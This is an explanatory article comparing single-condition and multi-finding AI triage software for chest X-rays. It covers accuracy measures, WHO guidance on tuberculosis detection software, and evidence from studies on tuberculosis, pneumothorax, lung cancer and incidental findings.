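# Single-condition and multi-finding AI triage of chest X-rays: what a broader model can detect and what it costs

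## How chest X-ray triage models work and how broad they can be

Chest X-ray triage software analyses an image shortly after it is taken and helps decide whether a doctor reads it ahead of others, whether the patient goes for a further test, or whether the image can wait. Some products detect only one condition, such as a collapsed lung, while others report more than a hundred findings on the same image. Developers, radiologists and health services disagree about how broad such software should be.

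A chest X-ray records how much of an X-ray beam passes through the chest. Bone and heart muscle absorb more of the beam than air-filled lung does. The image is two-dimensional, so structures at different depths overlap. Jones, Buchlak and colleagues (2021) note in *Chest radiographs and machine learning* that the ribs and the mediastinum (the heart, great vessels and other tissue between the lungs) obscure up to 40% of the lung. A shallow breath or a wire across the chest makes the image even harder to read, and reported error rates have not changed for decades. Doctors order many chest X-rays because the test is fast, cheap and low in radiation.

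England recorded about 8.0 million chest X-rays between April 2025 and March 2026, according to provisional monthly counts in NHS England's *Diagnostic Imaging Dataset Statistical Release* (2026). General practitioners ordered just under a quarter of them. A radiologist, a doctor who specialises in medical images, usually writes the formal report, but in many settings a general practitioner or another physician interprets the X-ray first, according to *External Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Triaging System for Chest X-Rays*.

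The median wait for a report in England is two days, and 28% of the chest X-rays taken in March 2026 had a report the same day. But across all types of scan, 940,900 results took longer than a month in 2025, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *NHS spent record £1.4bn on short-term fixes to radiologist shortage*. The target is four weeks for every result. Staffing explains much of the delay. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* reports a UK shortfall of 2,313 full-time consultants, or 32%. Demand for complex imaging grew by 9% in a year when the workforce grew by 4.3%, and those scans need the same readers as X-rays.

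In many hospitals, radiologists still read images in the order they join the worklist, the queue of images waiting to be read. According to *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, the ordering doctor's note on urgency is often incomplete or ambiguous. An X-ray showing a collapsed lung can therefore wait behind dozens of normal ones.

### From image to flag

CheXNet, which Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) built to detect pneumonia, is now dated, but its design is simple enough to follow from start to finish. It first shrinks the X-ray to a grid of 224 by 224 pixels, or about 50,000 brightness values. A convolutional neural network with 121 layers then passes small filters over the grid. Filters in the early layers respond to edges and changes of shade, and later layers combine those responses into larger patterns. By the last layer, the image has become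 a list of numbers, called its features. The network learns to compute these features by training on labelled images.

The last layer multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b)

Here the h's are the features, the w's are the weights for pneumonia, b is a constant, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns a large negative total into a score near 0 and a large positive one into a score near 1.

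To turn scores into decisions, somebody has to choose a threshold, say 0.6, and the software flags every image that scores above it. A flagged image then moves up the worklist, or the patient goes for another test.

In this first form, CheXNet was a single-condition model, with one output for one named disease. Rajpurkar and colleagues then made it a multi-finding model by replacing the last layer with one that had 14 outputs and training the network on the summed error over 14 findings. A finding is anything that a reader or a model can report on an X-ray. All 14 outputs use the same features, but each has its own set of weights. Adding a finding therefore adds one row of weights and almost no computing time, whereas 14 separate single-condition models need 14 full networks and 14 passes over the image. Sharing features may or may not reduce accuracy.

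Each output also has its own sigmoid, so the scores need not add up to one and several can be high together. This matters because an abnormal chest X-ray seldom shows only one finding. The CheXNet paper includes an image of a patient with a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall, which lets the lung collapse) and the tube doctors had put in to treat it. Another image shows several areas of pneumonia. Fourteen yes-or-no answers allow 2¹⁴ = 16,384 combinations, and a model that had to pick a single label would lose most of that information.

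A model that detects more findings requires more decisions. Each finding needs its own threshold, and a hospital that uses the flags to order its worklist also has to decide which findings are urgent. For example, an X-ray showing a pneumothorax should move up the worklist, but one showing only a long-standing enlarged heart probably should not.

### What the accuracy figures mean

Sensitivity is how often the model flags images that have the finding, and specificity is how often it doesn't flag images that lack it. A radiologist opening a flagged image wants to know how likely the flag is to be right. This is the positive predictive value, which sensitivity and specificity don't determine on their own because it also depends heavily on prevalence, the share of patients who have the finding.

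Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90%, and 1,000 patients have an X-ray.

| | 10% prevalence | 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the finding | 100 | 10 |
| Correctly flagged | 90 | 9 |
| Missed | 10 | 1 |
| Patients without the finding | 900 | 990 |
| Falsely flagged | 90 | 99 |
| Correctly left unflagged | 810 | 891 |
| All flags | 180 | 108 |
| Positive predictive value | 50% | 8% |

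The model is equally good in both columns. At 10% prevalence every second flag is right; at 1%, one in twelve. In general,

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

and when the finding is rare, the false alarms in the second half of the denominator swamp everything else.

Real deployments show the same drop. Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, reviewed software that separates normal from abnormal X-rays and reconstructed the counts for most studies from their published accuracy figures. In a study from East Kent in England, about half of 993 X-rays were abnormal, and 497 of the software's 602 flags (83%) were correct. At visa screening centres in the United Arab Emirates, only 1.5% of 1.3 million X-rays were abnormal, and 18,883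 of 373,191 flags (5%) were correct. Specificity was similar, at 79% in East Kent and 73% in the Emirates. If the software in the Emirates had matched the East Kent sensitivity and specificity, fewer than 7% of its flags would have been correct.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If a lower threshold took the model in the table to 95% sensitivity and 80% specificity, then at 10% prevalence it would catch five more patients and raise 90 more false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the consequences of a miss and of a false alarm, which accuracy figures don't measure.

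Researchers often report the AUC (area under the curve) instead, which doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the model scores a random image with the finding above a random image without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect ranking. Because the AUC doesn't depend on prevalence, it is useful for comparing models but a poor guide to how many false alarms a department will get. A multi-finding model has one AUC per finding, and an average can hide large differences between them. In the 14-output CheXNet, they ranged from 0.73 for infiltration, a loose term for hazy shadowing, to 0.94 for emphysema.

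All of these figures depend on a reference standard, the answer against which the model is scored. This can be a sputum test for tuberculosis or a CT scan for a lung nodule, but for many other findings the best available standard is the opinion of radiologists. *Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis* tested a 14-finding model called CheXNeXt against the majority vote of three chest specialists. Ahmad, Milne and colleagues (2023) reviewed 46 studies in *Machine Learning Augmented Interpretation of Chest X-rays* and found that the most common standard was a consensus of three general radiologists.

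Radiologists' opinions are a weak standard for judging a model. Rajpurkar and colleagues asked four radiologists to label 420 X-rays, then scored each radiologist's pneumonia labels against those of the other three and of the model, CheXNet. The radiologists averaged 0.387 on the F1 scale, which combines sensitivity with positive predictive value and has a maximum of 1. CheXNet scored 0.435, which the paper's title calls radiologist-level. That description is accurate, but the radiologists agreed so little about which patients had pneumonia that beating their average is only weak evidence that the model is accurate.

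### Three jobs called triage

People use the word triage for three different jobs, and a miss costs something different in each.

One use of triage software is to move suspected cases up the worklist. A radiologist still reads every image, so a patient whose finding the software misses waits about as long as before, or somewhat longer if other patients are moved ahead. *Chest X-ray in Emergency Radiology* describes a test of HealthPNX, a pneumothorax alert product, on 588 X-rays. Three radiologists took 8 minutes on average to reach the diagnosis with it and 69 minutes without. Jones and colleagues point out that a model which moves up only pneumothorax necessarily moves down other emergencies, such as free gas under the diaphragm, a sign of a perforated gut. Several of them work for a company that sells a much broader product, but their point follows from how any queue works.

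Selecting people for a confirmatory test is a different task. The standard example is tuberculosis screening, where the software is usually called computer-aided detection (CAD). People whose X-rays score above the threshold give a sputum sample, and the rest go home. Anyone with tuberculosis whom the software misses therefore doesn't get tested, while a false alarm adds the cost of a laboratory test and causes some worry.

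The same approach suits lung cancer, with a CT scan as the next step. *AI-Assisted Routine Chest X-Rays May Expand Opportunities for Lung Cancer Detection* (Cipriano, 2026) reports on a multinational study in which AI-assisted analysis of nearly 500,000 routine chest X-rays identified 209 undiagnosed lung cancers, about one per 2,400 images. A model with 99% specificity would raise about 5,000 false alarms over that many images, or about 24 for each cancer found.

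The remaining job is to set normal images aside, which radiologists call rule-out. This use relies on the software's negative results. If nobody reads the images that the software has cleared, a miss may go unnoticed until the patient falls ill, so sensitivity has to be very high for every abnormality that matters. In the 11 studies that Vasilev and colleagues reviewed, the software set aside between 15.0% and 99.8% of X-rays. A larger share is not necessarily better, since the software in the study with the 99.8% figure missed a third of the abnormal images.

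A threshold that suits one of these jobs can be wrong for another, even with the same model and finding. Claims that a product "works for triage" therefore mean little unless the job is specified.

### From one finding to 124

CheXNet was extended from one finding to 14 in the same paper because its training data had 14 disease labels. That dataset, ChestX-ray14, is a public collection of 112,120 images from 30,805 patients. Each image carries up to 14 labels, which software extracted from the written radiology reports. Researchers used the dataset widely, and 14 was still the most common number of findings when Ahmad and colleagues looked at studies from 2020 to 2022 of models that report more than two. Many models handled fewer than eight findings, while three handled far more than the rest, with 54, 72 and 124.

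The 124-finding model became a commercial product, Annalise Enterprise CXR, and that review's lead authors work for the company that makes it. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Annalise Enterprise CXR* (2024) gives its intended use as helping clinicians who interpret chest X-rays of patients aged 16 and over. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which clears medical devices for sale, lists Annalise Enterprise as triage and notification software in its *510(k) Premarket Notification* database, with a decision dated 3 March 2026.

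The number of findings a model detects is an imperfect measure of its breadth, because developers choose how finely to divide them. ChestX-ray14 has separate labels for pneumonia, consolidation and infiltration, which overlap heavily on an X-ray, and for nodules and masses, which differ mainly in size. A list twice as long therefore does not necessarily cover twice as much disease. Lists can also be longer than 124 findings. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* (Matsuo, Nishio and colleagues, 2026) describes PadChest, a Spanish dataset with labels for 174. A count of findings is much less meaningful for vision-language models, which the same overview covers, because they combine an image network with a language model and can draft a whole report in prose.

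There are three competing views on how many conditions a triage model should cover. The first is that each condition should have its own model, built, tuned and tested for a single clinical decision. The second is that one model should report as many findings as it can, because a patient's disease isn't known in advance and prioritizing one condition can delay other emergencies. The third is that a model should first determine only whether the X-ray is normal, and a radiologist should identify what is wrong in the abnormal ones.

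## The case for one model per condition

Staff in a tuberculosis screening programme are looking for one disease, so they need the software only to indicate who should give a sputum sample. One threshold is enough for that. A laboratory then tests the sample for the tuberculosis bacterium, either with a rapid molecular test such as Xpert or by culture. Because treatment doesn't start until that result is back, a false positive from the software shouldn't put anybody on months of drugs.

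The laboratory result is also the reference standard, so a tuberculosis model is tested against the presence of bacteria, whereas CheXNet was tested only against radiologists' opinions. A programme can also count each month how many of the people it flags have tuberculosis confirmed by the laboratory, and raise the threshold if too many samples come back negative. Missed cases are harder to count because people who score below the threshold normally give no sample.

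Few other findings on a chest X-ray come with a decisive test and an agreed next step. An old scar or a slightly enlarged heart may need no action. The argument for single-condition models is that developers should start from a decision somebody has to make, build and test the software for that decision, and leave out any output that nobody plans to act on.

### What WHO recommends

The World Health Organization (WHO, 2021) recommended that programmes may use CAD "in place of human readers" to interpret digital chest X-rays. The recommendation covers screening and triage for tuberculosis in people aged 15 and over, in populations where WHO advises screening. It is conditional, and WHO rated the certainty of the evidence as low. WHO (2025) kept the recommendation in a guideline on tuberculosis and other illnesses.

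The evidence came from three independent evaluations of three products, CAD4TB, INSIGHT CXR and qXR. According to WHO, its guideline panel did not know which brand was which. The panel compared each product's specificity, at the threshold that gave 90% sensitivity for laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis, with that of human readers in the same studies. The specificity ranges overlapped so much that the panel saw little difference. Some members thought this comparison understated the software's value, since in many places general practitioners with less skill than the study readers read the X-rays.

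The WHO panel listed as a drawback that CAD "cannot detect other lung pathologies beyond TB". It thought that screening for several chest conditions at once could appeal to programmes, but it had no data on how well CAD distinguished between them. WHO's recommendation is narrow because the panel lacked this evidence, and the panel did not conclude that screening for more conditions does harm.

The list of products grew in June 2025, when WHO approved six. WHO had invited manufacturers to submit their software in 2024, according to the announcement reproduced in EATG's *WHO approves six software products* (2025). FIND, a Geneva foundation that evaluates diagnostic tests, then assessed the products on its own platform. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (2026) reports that the platform holds X-rays mostly from low- and middle-income countries, linked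 to laboratory results and expert readings. WHO's policy statement, *Use of computer-aided detection software for tuberculosis screening* (2025), covers screening in the community and in health facilities. The approval is for finding tuberculosis in people aged 15 and over, who still need a confirmatory test before treatment. The announcement mentions no other finding.

WHO had already drafted a more explicit division of labour in a specification for manufacturers seeking its prequalification. The draft (WHO, 2024) required an intended use limited to abnormalities suggestive of tuberculosis. It left the radiographer who takes the X-ray to check image quality and spot foreign bodies and implanted devices. Broader models also report these things, but the radiographer can repeat a bad image on the spot.

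### Seven products in seven countries

*A multi-country head-to-head accuracy comparison* (Worodria, Castro and colleagues, 2026) tested seven products on the same 3,901 adults, who had come to outpatient clinics in India, Madagascar, the Philippines, South Africa, Tanzania, Uganda and Vietnam after at least two weeks of cough. The minimum target for a tuberculosis triage test is 90% sensitivity with 70% specificity.

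With sensitivity fixed at 90%, specificity ranged from 30.9% to 73.5%. CAD4TB had the highest specificity, and qXR and INSIGHT CXR also exceeded 70%. DrAid, Genki, InferRead and Radify did not.

The spread makes a large difference to a laboratory's workload. In this cohort, about 230 of every 1,000 patients have tuberculosis. Any of the products, set to 90% sensitivity, flags 207 of those 230 and misses 23. The best one also flags 204 people without the disease, so the laboratory tests 411 samples instead of 1,000, and about half are positive. The worst flags 532 people without the disease, so the laboratory tests 739.

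Accuracy also varied by country, as an earlier analysis of five of the products in nearly the same patients showed. With a single CAD4TB threshold for all countries, sensitivity ranged from 80% in Tanzania to 95.5%, and specificity from 67% to 83.6%. Only South Africa met both targets, with 93.3% sensitivity and 71.6% specificity. When the researchers instead set a separate threshold for each country to reach 90% sensitivity, specificity was between 76.7% and 80.9% in Vietnam, South Africa and Madagascar, between 64.4% and 68.3% in the Philippines, Uganda and India, and 47.6% in Tanzania. Three-quarters of the Tanzanian patients with tuberculosis had low bacterial loads, so their X-rays probably showed less visible disease.

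According to Worodria and colleagues, setting a separate threshold didn't solve the problem for people with HIV, people aged 50 and over, or people who had had tuberculosis before. In the earlier analysis, CAD4TB's specificity at 90% sensitivity was 46% in people with HIV and 58% in those with past tuberculosis, whose lungs often have old scars.

"One threshold" therefore means, at best, one threshold per place, and each has to be determined locally. *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters* is a 2021 toolkit for doing this. The 2026 review describes the usual method as a short study in routine patients before the programme starts, with another check after any substantial software update. This takes effort, but a national programme can do it when there is only a single score and a single laboratory result to compare.

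The ranking is weak evidence that narrow software performs better. The top-ranked product, CAD4TB, reported only tuberculosis in the version tested in the earlier analysis, while the other four products also reported other abnormalities. But CAD4TB led the next product by just 3.5 percentage points, and two of the broader products also met the target. The products also differ in their training images and in many other ways, so the lead may not come from CAD4TB's narrower scope.

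### 93,319 X-rays in Yichang

The most striking results for a single-condition model come from Yichang, a city in central China. *AI-Powered Chest X-Ray for Diagnosing Pulmonary Tuberculosis* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a retrospective test of the model on 93,319 X-rays, one per patient, taken at 7 county hospitals and 32 township health centres between 2022 and 2024. The patients had come in with symptoms, and a radiologist had already reported every image. In the tuberculosis register, which was the reference standard, 273 patients (0.3%) had bacteriologically confirmed disease within six months of the X-ray.

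The software was JF CXR-1, version 2, from the Chinese company JF Healthcare. It gives a probability of active tuberculosis between 0 and 1 and a heat map of the suspicious area. Jiang and colleagues describe no other output, so this is strictly a single-condition model. JF Healthcare's software had earlier been one of six products that matched an expert reader in *Independent evaluation of 12 artificial intelligence solutions for the detection of tuberculosis*, published in 2021.

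At the manufacturer's threshold of 0.35, the software flagged 229 of the 273 cases, including all 70 in which the radiologists' reports had named tuberculosis. It also flagged 13,286 people with no confirmed tuberculosis, so its positive predictive value was 1.7%, compared with 10.3% for the radiologists. Jiang and colleagues break the flags down by score, so readers can calculate the results at other thresholds.

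| Rule | X-rays flagged | Confirmed cases among them | Share of the 273 cases | Flags per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' reports | 679 | 70 | 26% | 10 |
| Software, score above 0.35 | 13,515 | 229 | 84% | 59 |
| Software, score above 0.44 | 10,687 | 223 | 82% | 48 |
| Software, score above 0.56 | 7,692 | 212 | 78% | 36 |
| Software, score above 0.75 | 4,618 | 189 | 69% | 24 |

Raising the threshold from 0.35 to 0.56 removes 43% of the flags and misses 17 more cases. Even at 0.75, the software finds well over twice as many cases as were identified in the reports. A programme manager can ask the laboratory how many samples it can take and choose a threshold from this table to match. That is hard to do with twenty findings, because each has its own table and the consequences of a miss differ for each.

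A positive predictive value of 1.7% is less of a problem when the next step is a sputum test. The 13,515 flags over three years average about two a week at each of the 39 facilities.

Jiang and colleagues instead propose that radiologists read only the flagged X-rays. This would have cut their reading by 85.5%, from 93,319 images to 13,515, without losing any of the 70 cases they had found. But it would not by itself find the other 159 cases, because radiologists had already read those images and had not reported tuberculosis. If they read them the same way again, the total would stay at 70. It would reach 229 only if every flag led to further testing, whatever the radiologist thought of the image. Jiang and colleagues therefore give the yield of their scheme as anywhere between 25.6% and 83.9%.

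The comparison also favours the software more than it appears to. A radiologist got credit only if the report's conclusion named tuberculosis, so one who wrote "pneumonia, repeat in two weeks" would have counted as missing the case. Jiang and colleagues call the comparison asymmetric because it sets a specialised program against busy radiologists doing general work. But the study probably also overcounts the software's false alarms. Nobody followed up the flagged patients, so some of the 13,286 counted as false alarms may have had undiagnosed tuberculosis.

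The software flagged only 20 of 32 tuberculosis cases in the county hospitals, compared with 209 of 241 in the township centres. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the hospitals see tuberculosis at an earlier stage and see more of the other lung diseases that resemble it. Under the proposed scheme, no radiologist would look at the remaining 79,804 X-rays, even if they showed other abnormalities.

A programme in Vietnam did send people for sputum tests, and its results are a check on those from Yichang. In *Computer-Aided Detection for Chest Radiography to Improve the Quality of Tuberculosis Diagnosis*, software and physicians each read 24,945 X-rays in up to eight district facilities over nine months of 2022. The software flagged 3,650 and the physicians 2,281. Of the 2,061 people with a valid Xpert result, 397 had tuberculosis. The software and the physician had both flagged the X-rays of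 1,337 of these people, of whom 387 had tuberculosis, compared with 10 of the other 724.

The extra flags seem to have added very little in Vietnam, but they would have more than tripled the yield in Yichang. Many people with a flag had no valid test, which weakens the comparison. Still, the most likely explanation is that the Vietnamese physicians were looking for tuberculosis and the Yichang radiologists mostly weren't. The benefit of a single-condition model depends heavily on how well someone is already looking for that condition.

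### Collapsed lungs

Pneumothorax is the usual emergency example. In its most dangerous form, tension pneumothorax, trapped air builds up pressure in the chest and can kill quickly. The question is again narrow, and the clear response to a flag is for a clinician to open the image immediately. But there is no equivalent of the sputum test, so developers generally use agreement among radiologists as their reference standard.

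One of these devices is Annalise Enterprise CXR Triage Pneumothorax, which the FDA cleared in February 2022. To qualify for this class of device, it needed an AUC above 0.95 and a sensitivity and specificity above 80%. The clearance summary, in a copy published by Innolitics, reports an AUC of 0.979 on 949 X-rays from four US hospital sites, 413 of which showed a pneumothorax. The manufacturer offers three thresholds, and the summary gives the accuracy of each. The last two columns below apply those figures to 10,000 X-rays of which 100 show a pneumothorax, a much lower share than the 44% in the test set.

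| Setting | Sensitivity | Specificity | Found, of 100 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours sensitivity | 96.6% | 84.1% | 97 | 1,574 |
| Balanced (default) | 93.9% | 92.2% | 94 | 772 |
| Favours specificity | 89.1% | 95.7% | 89 | 426 |

At the default setting, about one flag in nine would be correct. A department that finds this too many false alarms can switch to the setting in the last row, which removes 346 of them but also loses five correct flags. Those five patients' X-rays would still be read in the usual order.

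Other devices have similar reported accuracy, but each was tested on its own set of images, so the figures can't be used to rank them. BriefCase reached 94.2% sensitivity and 90.8% specificity on 619 X-rays, according to RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI*, a guide to US regulation. Innolitics gives 97% sensitivity and 98% specificity for EFAI PNXXR on 800 images.

Hillis and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence Model for Detection of Pneumothorax and Tension Pneumothorax*, tested the Annalise device in nearly 1,000 patients from four US hospitals. The vendor helped fund and design the study. Sensitivity was 94% and specificity 92%, close to the figures in the FDA summary. Although the task was only to detect pneumothorax, other findings on the image affected the model's accuracy. Radiology Business' *AI triages pneumothorax patients with differentiated diagnoses* reports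 that the model raised more false alarms when the X-ray showed a rib fracture, air under the skin or signs of chest surgery. Specificity fell below 80% in some of these groups. All three often accompany a pneumothorax, and Hillis and colleagues think the model had learned to use them as evidence of one, even after the lung had re-expanded.

Specialised training seems to have helped a lot, at least until recently. *Evaluating AI Models for Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs*, from December 2025, tested two general-purpose AI models on 2,000 X-rays, half of which showed a pneumothorax. One model found 57% of the cases. The other found 88%, but only 55% of its positive answers were right, when calling every image positive would have scored 50%. General models have improved quickly since then, so the gap between them and specialised models may have narrowed.

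### One approved use, many outputs

The main objection to this argument is that many products sold for a single condition also detect others. *Detection of other pathologies when utilising computer-assisted digital solutions for TB screening* (Sebastian, Olaru and colleagues, 2024) tested three tuberculosis screening products on 517 abnormal X-rays from patients without tuberculosis at a German university hospital. Each product scored a range of other findings separately, and the researchers compared these scores with one radiologist's reading, using the thresholds the companies recommend.

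| Sensitivity for | INSIGHT CXR | qXR | DrAID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 100% | 93% | 97% |
| Nodule (for INSIGHT CXR, nodule or mass) | 83% | 70% | 69% |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) | 76% | 58% | 65% |
| Enlarged heart | 55% | 47% | 51% |

"Single-condition" often describes what a regulator has approved rather than what the underlying network can detect, although CAD4TB and JF CXR-1 are exceptions. The FDA cleared a version of qXR for pneumothorax and pleural effusion, and its intended use does not include tuberculosis. The 2022 clearance for the Annalise device excludes any anomaly other than pneumothorax, yet its maker also sells the 124-finding product. By 2025 the company had clearance for a single device covering pneumothorax, pleural effusion, free gas in the abdomen and spinal fractures, according to Innolitics' *Annalise Enterprise*.

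qXR and INSIGHT CXR score many findings, and both met the tuberculosis target in the pooled results from seven countries, though not in every country individually. This seriously weakens one version of the argument for single-condition models, that a network has to be narrow to be good.

The claim about decisions is much better supported. A health service should act on an output only if somebody has tested it for that action. In the table above, the same three products that caught nearly every pneumothorax missed about half of the enlarged hearts. Some of that gap may come from relying on one radiologist, but a hospital would still be wrong to trust the heart score because the pneumothorax score was excellent. A single-condition product can therefore be a broad network with most of its outputs switched off until someone has checked them.

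The argument for single-condition models is weak for patients who are flagged for tuberculosis because they have a different lung disease. In the German images, INSIGHT CXR flagged possible tuberculosis in 24% of patients, qXR in 29% and DrAID in 2%. All three flagged patients with silicosis, a lung disease caused by inhaled dust. qXR flagged 90% of the silicosis patients, and even DrAID flagged 40%. The sputum test would correctly rule out tuberculosis in these patients, but a programme that checks only for tuberculosis would then send them home without looking for the silicosis that triggered the flag.

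One way to detect other abnormalities is to add a second model without changing the first. *Prospective Multi-Site Validation of AI to Detect Tuberculosis and Chest X-Ray Abnormalities* (Kazemzadeh, Kiraly and colleagues, 2024) evaluated one model for tuberculosis and another for any abnormality in a study that recruited 1,978 adults with symptoms. With both models, a programme can keep its tuberculosis threshold and still refer patients to a doctor if they have a negative sputum test but an abnormal X-ray.

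## The case for one model that reports many findings

A tuberculosis programme knows in advance which disease it is looking for, but most chest X-rays are taken before anyone knows what is wrong with the patient. The patient may have a cough, a fever, chest pain or a recent fall, and the image may show the cause, something unrelated, or both. By then the health service has paid for the X-ray and the patient has had the radiation, and producing another output takes almost no extra computation. Supporters of multi-finding models argue that checking such an image for only one condition discards information that could help the patient.

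Lung cancer is a good example. In the study Cipriano reports, software analysed nearly 500,000 routine X-rays from 41 hospitals in Poland, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Romania, ordered for any reason, including injuries. Radiologists selected 4,288 of them for follow-up, and 209 of those (4.9%) led to a new cancer diagnosis. Of the 189 patients with usable data, 45.5% were younger than 55 or older than 75, outside the age limits of the Czech CT screening programme.

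The presenter is an executive at Carebot, an AI company in Prague. Cipriano describes no comparison group, so it isn't clear how many of the 209 cancers radiologists would have found without the software. The study is better evidence for running software on every X-ray than for giving it many outputs, since a cancer-only model could have flagged the same images. But the case for checking every X-ray also applies to collapsed lungs, broken ribs and fluid around the lung. A hospital that bought a separate model for each finding would soon have a multi-finding system from a dozen suppliers instead of one.

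### People with a high tuberculosis score and no tuberculosis

Some of the evidence for broader models comes from tuberculosis screening. Between 2018 and 2021, a survey in 21 communities in Zambia and South Africa X-rayed 49,047 people and scored the images with CAD4TB. Ngosa, Moonga and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of non-tuberculosis abnormalities on digital chest x-rays with high CAD4TB scores*, followed up 525 people whose X-rays scored at least 70 out of 100 but who had no tuberculosis bacteria in their samples, no history of the disease and no current treatment. Two radiologists, each with about 20 years' experience, checked the X-rays for abnormalities other than tuberculosis.

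Both radiologists reported another abnormality in 245 of the 525 people (47%), though not always the same one. They agreed on fluid, thickening or calcification around the lung in 46 people, an enlarged heart in 26, atypical pneumonia in 14 and a nodule or mass in 11. Only 84 of the 525 had reported a cough, so many of the others probably had no plans to see a doctor about their chest.

The figure of 245 is uncertain because the radiologists gave the same overall answer on only 63% of the images, when chance alone would have produced 55%. They disagreed on about 195 images and agreed that only about 85 showed nothing else. The number of people with another abnormality could therefore be anywhere from 245 to about 440, depending on whether one radiologist's opinion is enough. Ngosa and colleagues also looked only at people with high tuberculosis scores, so somebody with an enlarged heart and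 clear lungs would probably have scored too low to be included.

*Incidental radiological findings during clinical tuberculosis screening in Lesotho and South Africa* (Glaser, Bosman and colleagues, 2023) describes in detail four patients who came to a clinic or hospital with suspected tuberculosis and had negative sputum tests. A radiologist in Switzerland read their X-rays remotely. The version of CAD4TB used had a threshold of 28.

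| Patient | Radiologist's finding | CAD4TB score | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 59 | Abnormal connection between an artery and a vein in the lung | 16 | Her cough eased and she sought no more care |
| Man, 28 | Pneumothorax | 36 | The hospital doctor chose to wait, and the lung re-expanded |
| Man, 20 | Severe bronchiectasis (permanently widened airways) | 39 | Six months later he had no treatment and no plan for any |
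| Woman, 47 | Probable fungus balls in old lung cavities | 62 | Staff referred her to a hospital clinic that already knew her |

If the software had been the only reader, the woman with the abnormal vessel would have gone home without further tests. Her condition can cause a stroke or a brain abscess. The man with the pneumothorax scored above the threshold, but the software's heat map didn't mark the collapsed lung, so a health worker would have sent him for a sputum test and had no reason to suspect anything else.

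Four hand-picked cases can't show how often this happens. In the study they came from, 6.6% of X-rays showed an abnormality unrelated to tuberculosis, compared with 25.6% that looked like possible tuberculosis. A longer list of findings would help a model detect the pneumothorax and probably the bronchiectasis. The vessel malformation is rare enough that many lists would leave it out.

### What the added outputs measure

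An enlarged heart, or cardiomegaly, is largely a matter of measurement. The usual test is the cardiothoracic ratio:

cardiothoracic ratio = greatest width of the heart ÷ greatest inner width of the chest

In adults, radiologists usually consider the heart enlarged when the cardiothoracic ratio is above 0.5. Software measures this ratio about as well as people do. *The Performance of a Deep Learning-Based Automatic Measurement Model* compared a model with two chest radiologists on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.959 between the model and the radiologists, and 0.972 between the two radiologists.

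The harder problem is that the ratio depends on how the radiographer took the X-ray. For the standard view, the patient stands with the chest against the detector and the beam enters through the back. A patient too ill to stand has the detector behind the back, and the beam enters from the front. The heart lies towards the front of the chest, so in this second view it is further from the detector, and the X-ray source is usually closer too. Both make the heart's shadow larger, for the same reason that a hand casts a bigger shadow when it moves towards the lamp:

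width on the image = true width × (source to detector ÷ source to object)

The same heart can count as enlarged in a bedside X-ray but not in the standard view. For example, a patient might have a heart 14 cm wide in a chest 29 cm wide and 24 cm deep. If the standard view places the source 180 cm from the detector, the heart 8 cm from it and the widest part of the chest 12 cm from it, the heart measures 14.7 cm on the image and the chest 31.1 cm, a ratio of 0.47. If the bedside view places the source at 100 cm and the heart at 16 cm, with the widest part of the chest still at 12 cm, they measure 16.7 cm and 33.0 cm, and the ratio rises to 0.51. Lying down or taking a shallow breath pushes the diaphragm up and widens the heart further.

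A heart score is therefore hard to interpret unless the software has the right projection. Staff often enter the projection label by hand, and *Deep learning models for radiography body-part classification and chest radiograph projection/orientation classification* notes that such labels are often wrong or missing. The paper presents models that identify the projection from the image itself.

Roughly round shadows in the lung are called nodules if they are up to 3 cm across and masses if they are larger. Larger shadows are more likely to be cancer, but the 3 cm cutoff doesn't mark a change in the disease, and some products, including INSIGHT CXR, report nodules and masses together. Small nodules are easy to miss on an X-ray when they are behind a rib or the heart, so CT is the best reference standard.

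In *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence*, Damar and Yaman (2026) compared an eight-finding product with one emergency physician in 920 patients at a Turkish emergency department who had an X-ray and a CT scan within four hours. Their figures correspond to 98 patients with a nodule or mass on CT. The software flagged 62 and the physician 32, but neither flagged 22 of them. Even software that detects nodules well misses many, partly because some don't show on an X-ray at all.

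Most foreign bodies on chest X-rays are medical devices, such as breathing tubes, feeding tubes, lines into large veins, pacemakers and artificial heart valves. Others are objects that a patient has inhaled or swallowed. A model's output for foreign bodies can indicate either that an object is present or that it is in the wrong place. Detecting a misplaced object is much harder and usually more urgent. For example, a feeding tube that is correctly placed in the stomach needs no action, but it can kill the patient if it is in the lung.

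The available accuracy figures mostly concern whether a device is present. *Deep learning improves physician accuracy in the comprehensive detection of abnormalities* (Anderson, Tarder-Stoll and colleagues, 2024) tested Chest-CAD, a product that sorts suspicious areas into eight categories, including hardware. On 20,000 X-rays, every category had an AUC above 0.92. Radiologists marked hardware as present about half the time, so the category probably covers any device, whether or not it is well placed.

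*Development and External Validation of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Method* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports an AUC of 1.000 for support devices, using X-rays of patients with metal-framed heart valves. That figure calls for caution because the same model scored 1.000 for COVID-19, on which the best physician in the comparison scored 0.55, barely better than chance. When a model is perfect at something doctors can hardly do, the most likely explanation is that the positive and negative images came from different places and the network learned to tell the places apart.

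Neither result carries over to inhaled and swallowed objects. These objects are far rarer than pacemakers, so a model could miss all of them and its average over all hardware would hardly change. Food and many plastics barely show on an X-ray, so the only clue to an inhaled one may be an area of lung that has collapsed or trapped air beyond the blockage.

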